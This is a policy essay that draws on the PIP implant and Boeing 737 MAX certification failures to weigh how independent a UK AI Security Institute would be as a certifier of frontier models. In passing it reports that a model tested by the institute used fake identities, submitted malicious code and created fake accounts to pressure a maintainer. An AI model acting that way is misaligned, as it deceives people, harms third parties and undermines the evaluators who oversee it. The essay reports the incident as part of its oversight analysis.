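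The directive let TÜV arrive unannounced, test implants and request any information it could justify needing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never consulted PIP's business records or had an implant tested in that period. (The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported 13 inspections from 1997 to 2010.) TÜV's lawyers argued in court that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants (Medical Xpress, 2013).

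### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel based on industrial silicone. Employees hid this gel when TÜV announced a visit and deleted purchases of unapproved gel from the company's database, but they left the entries for the approved Nusil gel. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. They could have found the discrepancy by comparing Nusil gel purchases with the number of implants made, or by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

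TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to separate this gel from PIP's many other materials and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. That is a fair point about routine audits. Suppose a notified body audits 1,000 manufacturers, two of them are cheating, and stock changes make the totals look odd at 3% of the honest ones. The comparison would flag both cheats and about 30 honest companies, and auditors would have to investigate them all. But few honest companies could explain a year in which output tripled and purchases fell to zero.

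The French health-products agency, rather than TÜV, uncovered the fraud. Doctors had noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, according to Euronews (2021). The agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, found the unapproved gel and halted sales before the end of the month. TÜV then suspended its certificates. PIP went into liquidation, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

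TÜV argued that rupture rates had stayed close to those of other makers until late 2009, and that doctors' incident reports did not go to notified bodies. If so, TÜV did not receive the best evidence about the product it had certified. The agency did receive such reports, but it also took more than seven years to uncover the fraud.

### The Schmitt ruling and the French courts

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. Germany's federal court asked the Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body. The ruling of February 2017 has three parts:

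1. A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
2. If evidence suggests that a device may not comply, the body must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations, in the words of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).
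3. Notified bodies are there to protect patients, but national law decides whether a negligent body owes them compensation.

The judges reasoned that a body with unlimited discretion could ignore warning signs, which would make its duty to withdraw bad certificates meaningless. But under the ruling, a body that never opens the purchasing records may never see the evidence that would oblige it to open them. French courts avoided this problem because TÜV's auditors had already been in the purchasing department, where the missing gel was a visible warning sign.

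A French court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In a separate group of cases, the Aix court found against TÜV in February 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in all, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model.

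The Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault. It objected that the Aix court had counted harm from April 2001, before the fraud began. It also struck down the Paris court's September 2006 start date, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, so thirteen years after the inspection, judges were still deciding which women TÜV had to compensate.

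TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud. This is compatible with the civil judgments, since a certifier can be deceived and still be careless. MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) reports that Germany's federal court decided in 2020 that patients had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP but could have one outside it. Patients' rights against a certifier therefore depend partly on where they sue. The American draft bill of June 2026 would have ruled out most such claims by giving verifiers immunity.

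### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

The EU started to tighten its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and replaced the directive with the Medical Devices Regulation in 2017. Several of the new rules closely match the methods PIP used. A notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, so PIP would have had at least one during its fraud. For the riskiest devices, the body must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

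Supervision of the notified bodies changed too. A country can no longer approve one on its own. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* describes how national officials, the Commission and experts from other countries form a joint team, inspect the applicant and require it to correct any faults. Every existing body had to apply again, and some designations took more than two years.

Eighty bodies once had approval under the old directive. By May 2017 there were 55, according to Medtech Insight's *Hungary’s New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50*. At the end of 2020, five months before the new rules took effect, only 18 had qualified under them. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, shows how a backlog built up. The last two columns are running totals for the association's members, which made up most of the designated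 bodies.

| End of year | Designated bodies | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

In 2025, 48% of the answers gave an average wait of 13 to 18 months for a new certificate, and another 22% gave a longer one. Manufacturers caused some of the delay by sending incomplete files. The EU responded by letting older devices stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains. The reform was meant to catch frauds like PIP's, but it left many devices under the old rules for up to eighteen years after that fraud came to light.

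In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing some of the new rules. The proposal would limit unannounced audits and make audits less frequent, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reported in July that Team-NB had asked for changes to the planned reviews.

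Governments that set a high bar for AI certifiers and make certificates compulsory at once may similarly have to postpone the requirement. The EU might have had less trouble if it had started approving certifiers earlier and applied the new rules to the riskiest devices first.

### Boeing employees with the FAA's powers

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so for decades it appointed and supervised people in industry who could approve designs on its behalf. Under a system created in 2005, a manufacturer could instead run its own unit of such people. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority. Boeing chose, managed and paid them, while a local FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the unit.

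A manufacturer's engineers are useful for certification because they know the aircraft better than anyone else and can check routine matters quickly. But their careers depend on the company whose work they judge. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

By late 2016, the FAA had delegated about 90% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 as the twelfth version of a 1960s design, so its review focused on what had changed.

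### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves part of the tail to bring the nose down without a command from the pilot.

Boeing had a commercial reason to downplay this. Airlines wanted pilots to switch from the older 737 without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed.

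As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed two signals, one from a sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air and one showing unusually strong forces on the aircraft. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second signal. A single faulty sensor could then trigger it repeatedly.

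Boeing assessed the stronger version of MCAS itself and concluded that the hazard was no worse than before. This conclusion assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. A test pilot in a Boeing simulator had taken more than ten seconds in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not pass this result to the FAA. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The training officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

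In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS repeatedly until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, the agency estimated internally that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX on 13 March, later than China and the EU.

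In France, by contrast, an agency that had not certified PIP's implants stopped their sale within two weeks of its inspection. This fits the argument for separating enforcement from certification, though the French inspectors had found fraud, which is much easier to act on than a disputed estimate of risk.

### What the investigators found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, the divided loyalty of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. It also criticised what the committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), called the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight".

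The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification processes, AVweb reported. The FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, partly because its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old design. This finding is more worrying for anyone designing a certification scheme, because punishing rule-breakers would not have fixed the problem. In its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general's office made 14 recommendations and doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem through its oversight of Boeing's unit.

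How far Boeing deceived the FAA is partly disputed. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for training, but a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, the following year.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It keeps delegation but changes its terms:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer puts forward to act on its behalf, and give them advisers inside the agency.
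- It may not delegate approval of a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- Managers who put pressure on delegated employees face fines.

The law also required an outside panel to review manufacturers' units. In 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

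### Which causes would return with AI?

If an AI safety institute certified Wren, the imaginary frontier model, some causes of these failures would recur, and others would be easier to avoid.

| Cause | PIP | 737 MAX | Likely with an AI safety institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by the maker | Hid the gel and deleted purchases | Withheld a test result and played down MCAS | Swapping the product is harder; hiding results is easy |
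| A narrow legal task | No general duty to test implants or read business records | The review concentrated on changes to an old design | Yes |
| Commercial pressure | PIP paid TÜV | Boeing paid the people who acted for the FAA | Weaker, if the institute's own staff do the tests |
| Lost expertise in the public authority | Little sign of it | The FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS | Yes, if the institute delegates the testing |
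| Weak oversight of the checker | One country could approve a notified body alone | A few dozen officials watched 1,500 people | Yes |

PIP could show auditors one gel and use another because nobody tested the implants. With AI, the institute could open ordinary customer accounts and test the public version of Wren on any day, without the developer knowing which customers were testers. This would cost much less than a surprise factory inspection. But it wouldn't reveal how the developer uses a more powerful version inside the company. For that, the institute would need access to the developer's systems and staff.

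The Boeing simulator test more closely resembles what an AI developer might hide. A developer runs far more tests than any outsider, and an unwelcome result may exist only in its internal records. Requiring developers to disclose such results, with penalties for withholding them, would help more than another round of outside testing.

The certifier's legal task would also be narrow, because a certifier works from a written standard. Legislators could adopt the second part of the Schmitt ruling and require the certifier to follow up any evidence that a certified model is dangerous, even if the standard doesn't mention that danger. The certifier would also need to receive incident reports, which TÜV says it did not.

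A publicly funded institute would not lose income by failing Wren. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reports that TÜV's French subsidiary mixed up its audit work with the handling of PIP's payments, which a tax-funded institute could avoid. But the FAA did not depend on Boeing's fees either, and commercial pressure still reached its decisions through the Boeing employees who did the checking. A small institute with too many models to test might well ask developers' staff to run the tests and report the results, and would then have the same problem.

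Delegation can also make the authority less skilled. Officials who only read other people's analyses get less practice doing their own, and after some years they may not know which questions to ask. In 2021 the inspector general found the FAA still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). To maintain its skill, UK AISI would have to keep testing many models itself, even if private laboratories could do it more cheaply.

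Weak oversight of the certifier may be the hardest problem for an AI safety institute to avoid. Few organisations outside the AI companies could repeat the institute's tests, and some of the tests would be secret. An accreditation body could check the institute's procedures but might not notice if the institute's experts had missed something. Institutes in different countries could inspect one another, much as the EU's joint teams inspect notified bodies.

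### What two failures cannot show

The PIP and 737 MAX cases are famous because they went so badly. A certifier's successes, such as a company redesigning an implant after it fails a test, rarely make the news. The two cases therefore show how certification can fail, but not how often it does or whether another system would have done better. US airlines had no major crash at home for nearly sixteen years up to January 2025, and the FAA relied on delegation throughout. That doesn't prove delegation is safe, since aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, but a count of failures alone would leave out this record.

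Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The Aix court held that proper checks would necessarily have exposed PIP, but the judges already knew which company was cheating and which of its records to compare. TÜV's auditors had to find the one important discrepancy among everything else they saw.

The available statistics don't show whether notified bodies are lenient. By February 2026 they had refused 989 of about 31,900 applications under the 2017 Regulation, or 3%, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). This could reflect leniency, or it could mean that manufacturers prepare well and fix faults along the way. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025 for reasons ranging from bad audits to companies closing down, but the survey doesn't give a number for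 each reason.

NIST's early count of flawed encryption modules is more useful because it recorded problems that testing caught before certification. From its first year, an AI certifier could likewise publish how many models failed at the first attempt, what was wrong with them, and what their developers changed before they passed.

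## Would a public institute be independent of AI companies and of its own government?

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so a developer that dislikes its findings can't respond by taking its fees to another evaluator. But the developer can refuse to share its next model, or hire the tester who found a fault in the current one. Ministers can rewrite the institute's mission and cut its budget. These pressures would matter more if a British certificate decided whether Wren, the imaginary frontier model, could go on sale.

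### Seventeen days without new American models

UK AISI has never had a legal right to examine a model. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, contrary to an agreement made at the AI safety summit in November 2023. The committee wanted the government to name those developers.

In September 2026 the American government hindered the institute's testing. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. In July the institute had caught the previous version, Mythos 5, using fake identities during a cyber test, and some people wondered whether Anthropic was retaliating. IBTimes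 UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had given no reason and had not linked its decision to that finding.

A more likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", which would cover Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. The institute can test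 a model that is already on sale, as any customer can, but by then it is too late to fix a fault before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was at least a month.

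A 17-day hold is longer than the institute's lightest tests, which take a week or two, and it would use up 40% of the time if Wren's developer wanted to release it in six weeks. If British law had required a certificate, a decision made in Washington would have forced ministers to either delay Wren for British customers or let it go on sale untested.

CAISI is in a stronger position because most frontier developers are American, but it also works through agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

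### Staff, pay and computing

Few people outside AI companies know how to test a frontier model, so the institutes have hired from those companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had run a research team at OpenAI. People also leave the institutes for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic.

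In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic. He was not on UK AISI's staff, but he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter that September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah asked the AI minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person sit out certain decisions.

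These are individual cases, and they don't show that anyone softened a finding. Research on American patent examiners gives more reason for concern. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Testers at an AI safety institute face a similar temptation, with a larger gap between their pay and what companies offer. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but leading AI companies often pay several times as much. An institute could at least publish how many of its testers leave each year for companies whose models they tested.

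UK AISI depends less on developers for computing and tools. The UK government announced Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer, shortly before it founded the institute. The institute also wrote its own testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

A public supercomputer can't run Wren unless the developer hands over the weights. Testers normally send their questions to the developer's computers instead, so the developer controls which version answers, how much computing it may use and how long access lasts. Free computing credits, like those METR used at OpenAI, can add to this dependence. A public certifier could pay the commercial price if its budget were large enough.

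The institute also raises research money from companies it tests. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI launched in 2025. The fund pays outside researchers, so the contributions are not a fee for testing, but a certifier that asks applicants to support research it favours has another reason to stay on good terms with them.

### New governments, new missions

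The American institute began under President Biden with "Safety" in its name. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word and gave the renamed body, among other tasks, the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes how the administration first removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews but within eighteen months was blocking foreigners from some models and setting up reviews of new ones. The institute took its present name, which mentions superintelligence, that autumn.

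The British changes were milder. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The minister said the work concerned dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But in December 2025 an MP complained that the government had moved the institute's remit from safety to security (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

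In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the institute's parent, the science and technology department, with the business and trade department, according to *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (Civil Service World, 2026). The ministers who oversee the institute are now also responsible for trade.

None of this is evidence that a minister changed a test result, and elected governments are entitled to change their priorities. But buyers need a certificate to mean the same thing from year to year. For example, if a new government tells the institute to stop testing for bias, two products with the same mark may have passed different tests.

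Ministers also expect the institute to help the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the institute works with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". Several British regulators already have a legal duty to consider economic growth, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them about how they balance growth with safety.

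Suppose the institute had such a duty as a certifier, and the standard required Wren's safeguards to withstand a skilled team for 200 hours. The team gets through after 196 hours. Officials can't change that result, but they may have to decide whether one of the team's methods broke the rules, or whether the developer can have a retest next week or must wait until next month. If the developer is planning a large data centre in Britain, a growth duty gives officials a lawful reason to decide those questions in its favour. The duty could also tempt them to be strict with a foreign company that competes with a British one.

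Parliament could reduce this risk by letting ministers weigh growth publicly when they approve the standard, and forbidding the institute to consider it in individual cases. A more drastic remedy would be to have separate agencies promote the industry and regulate it. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both jobs, and divided them between separate agencies.

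### Marking its own work

A body that writes a test, applies it and handles complaints about the result is reviewing its own work. Suppose the institute has certified 12 models with one cyber test, and the developer of a thirteenth model that failed complains that the test is faulty. If the complaint is right, the institute may have to reopen those 12 certificates and explain why it didn't notice the fault sooner. Its staff would therefore have good reason to look for flaws in the complaint instead. Ministers gave a similar reason for refusing to let the construction regulator certify products.

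UK AISI faced a small version of this problem after agents took unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

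The institute was open about the incident. It published a report and, in October, this second analysis of why the model misbehaved. The AI minister included the case in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on the summer's incidents. Anthropic also did its own analysis. But both investigators had something at stake, since the institute could be blamed for poor containment and Anthropic for the model's behaviour. If the institute had been certifying Mythos 5, it would have had to decide how far its own test was to blame before it could judge the model.

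Dividing the work would help. A standards committee could write the requirement, the institute could run the tests, and people who took no part in the testing could decide on certification. This would be hard in Britain, because the institute employs many of the people qualified for all three jobs.

### Which safeguards would help?

The safeguard British critics ask for most often is a legal right of access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of one among the gaps in British law. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier plan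 for a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and give the institute more distance from ministers.

A developer that wanted a British certificate would have to show the institute whatever it needed to see, so the institute would no longer have to ask for access as a favour.

Neither a certificate nor a right of access would have settled the September dispute. Parliament can make access a condition of selling in Britain, but the committee notes that American and Chinese firms, which develop most of the leading models, are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. If the American government forbade Anthropic to share a model, Anthropic would presumably obey, and British customers would have to wait for the model. Britain would need an agreement with the American government, ideally one that limits how long an American review can delay a British one.

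The institute's budget is easier to protect. Parliament could fund it for five years at a time, or charge developers a levy set by a formula. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many American banks, is funded by fees from those banks, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. But a levy on AI developers might fall on very few companies. If four developers paid equal shares, the institute would lose a quarter of its income if one left the British market. Being able to leave would give each developer some of the influence that taxpayer funding was meant to remove.

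Cooling-off periods make staff wait before moving from the institute to the companies it tests. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the supervisory agency. The same rule would suit testers who sign certificates. A ban on joining any AI company would be much harsher, and engineers who can earn more elsewhere might never join the institute. A government that wanted this wider ban would probably have to pay former testers while it lasted.

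Published reasons and a right of appeal guard against arbitrary refusals. An appeal panel could see the secret test questions while the public saw only the requirement and the reasoning. But a developer has no reason to appeal an undeserved pass, so officials who want to avoid appeals would learn to be lenient. The law could counter this by letting regulators, hospitals and other users challenge passes too.

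A separate body could also accredit the institute. In Britain this would be UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS could check whether the institute's decision-makers are independent of its testers and whether the institute handles complaints properly. It would find it harder to judge whether a team that failed to break Wren's safeguards was competent. UKAS's failings over Grenfell also suggest that its approval alone would not be enough.

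Experts from other institutes could fill part of that gap. If Japan accepted British certificates, it could insist on sending assessors to London. British ministers who interfered with one certificate would then risk losing foreign recognition for all of them. However, a foreign government can also threaten to withhold recognition, and a country that can delay access to models for its own reasons could delay recognition too.

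### A British proposal to divide the work

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri responded to the September dispute with a plan that relies less on early access. They proposed that the institute help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI, especially AI used in critical national infrastructure such as power and water, where they think Britain will need domestic evaluators. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them. Public buyers would have a list of reliable suppliers, and the firms could use the certificate to win private work.

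Under this plan, UKAS would accredit evaluators and would not certify any AI model or developer. A power company that wanted to use Wren would hire an accredited firm to test it, and the firm would report whether Wren was good enough for the job.

The plan deals well with two problems. The institute would write requirements but not assess anyone against them, so it could admit that a requirement was faulty without having to defend certificates it had issued. And where the buyer hires the evaluator, the evaluator's client wants to know about faults, whereas a developer wants its model to pass. That conflict of interest would return if developers hired the same firms to evaluate their own models.

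Making the institute a certifier helps less with access, because a private British firm has no more right to see an unreleased model than the institute has. It also creates a new conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British evaluators become trusted providers, in an industry that they say already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. An institute with that task may hesitate to set a requirement that most of those evaluators would fail. Parliament could give the promotional work to another part of government and leave the institute with the technical work.

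Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Writing requirements would take fewer people than testing every product, though the staff would still have to test some frontier models to keep up their skills.

### Would a private certifier be more independent?

A private certifier is further from ministers, but it doesn't escape most of these pressures.

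| Pressure | Public institute | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | None from applicants, if taxpayers pay | Strong, if the developer chooses and pays |
| Access to models | Voluntary in Britain, though a law could compel it | Depends on the client, unless a law gives a right |
| Jobs at developers | A temptation, made worse by lower pay | A temptation; pay may be closer to the developers' |
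| Ministers | Control its mission and usually its budget | Can investigate it or withdraw its approval |
| Promoting national industry | Possibly an official duty | Usually no duty, though a national champion may want favours |
| Reviewing its own tests | Likely, if it also writes them | Likely, if it also writes them |
| Consequences of poor work | Ministers or Parliament must act | May lose its licence, but leniency can also win clients |

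Private certifiers can have political trouble too, as UL did with the Cyber Trust Mark. If the White House had asked developers to keep new models from all foreign testers, a private laboratory in London would have been in the same position as UK AISI.

Governments currently have firmer grounds for worrying about fees than about political pressure, because the evidence about fees is much stronger. Researchers in Gujarat and elsewhere have measured leniency among checkers whose clients choose and pay them, but nobody has measured how often governments pressure their AI testers. The public record consists of a few renamings, one interruption in the supply of models and some job changes, and discreet pressure may leave no record.

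Political pressure on a public institute could do wider damage than commercial pressure on a private certifier when it does occur, though. A private certifier has most reason to favour its most valuable clients, and its competitors may still be honest. If a public institute has a monopoly, one government instruction could affect every certificate it issues.

Institutes in several countries could check for favouritism by testing the same models without seeing one another's verdicts. If CAISI kept passing American models that British and Japanese testers failed, but agreed with them about Chinese models, outsiders would have good reason to suspect CAISI of favouring American models. The British and Japanese testers would first need access to the American models.
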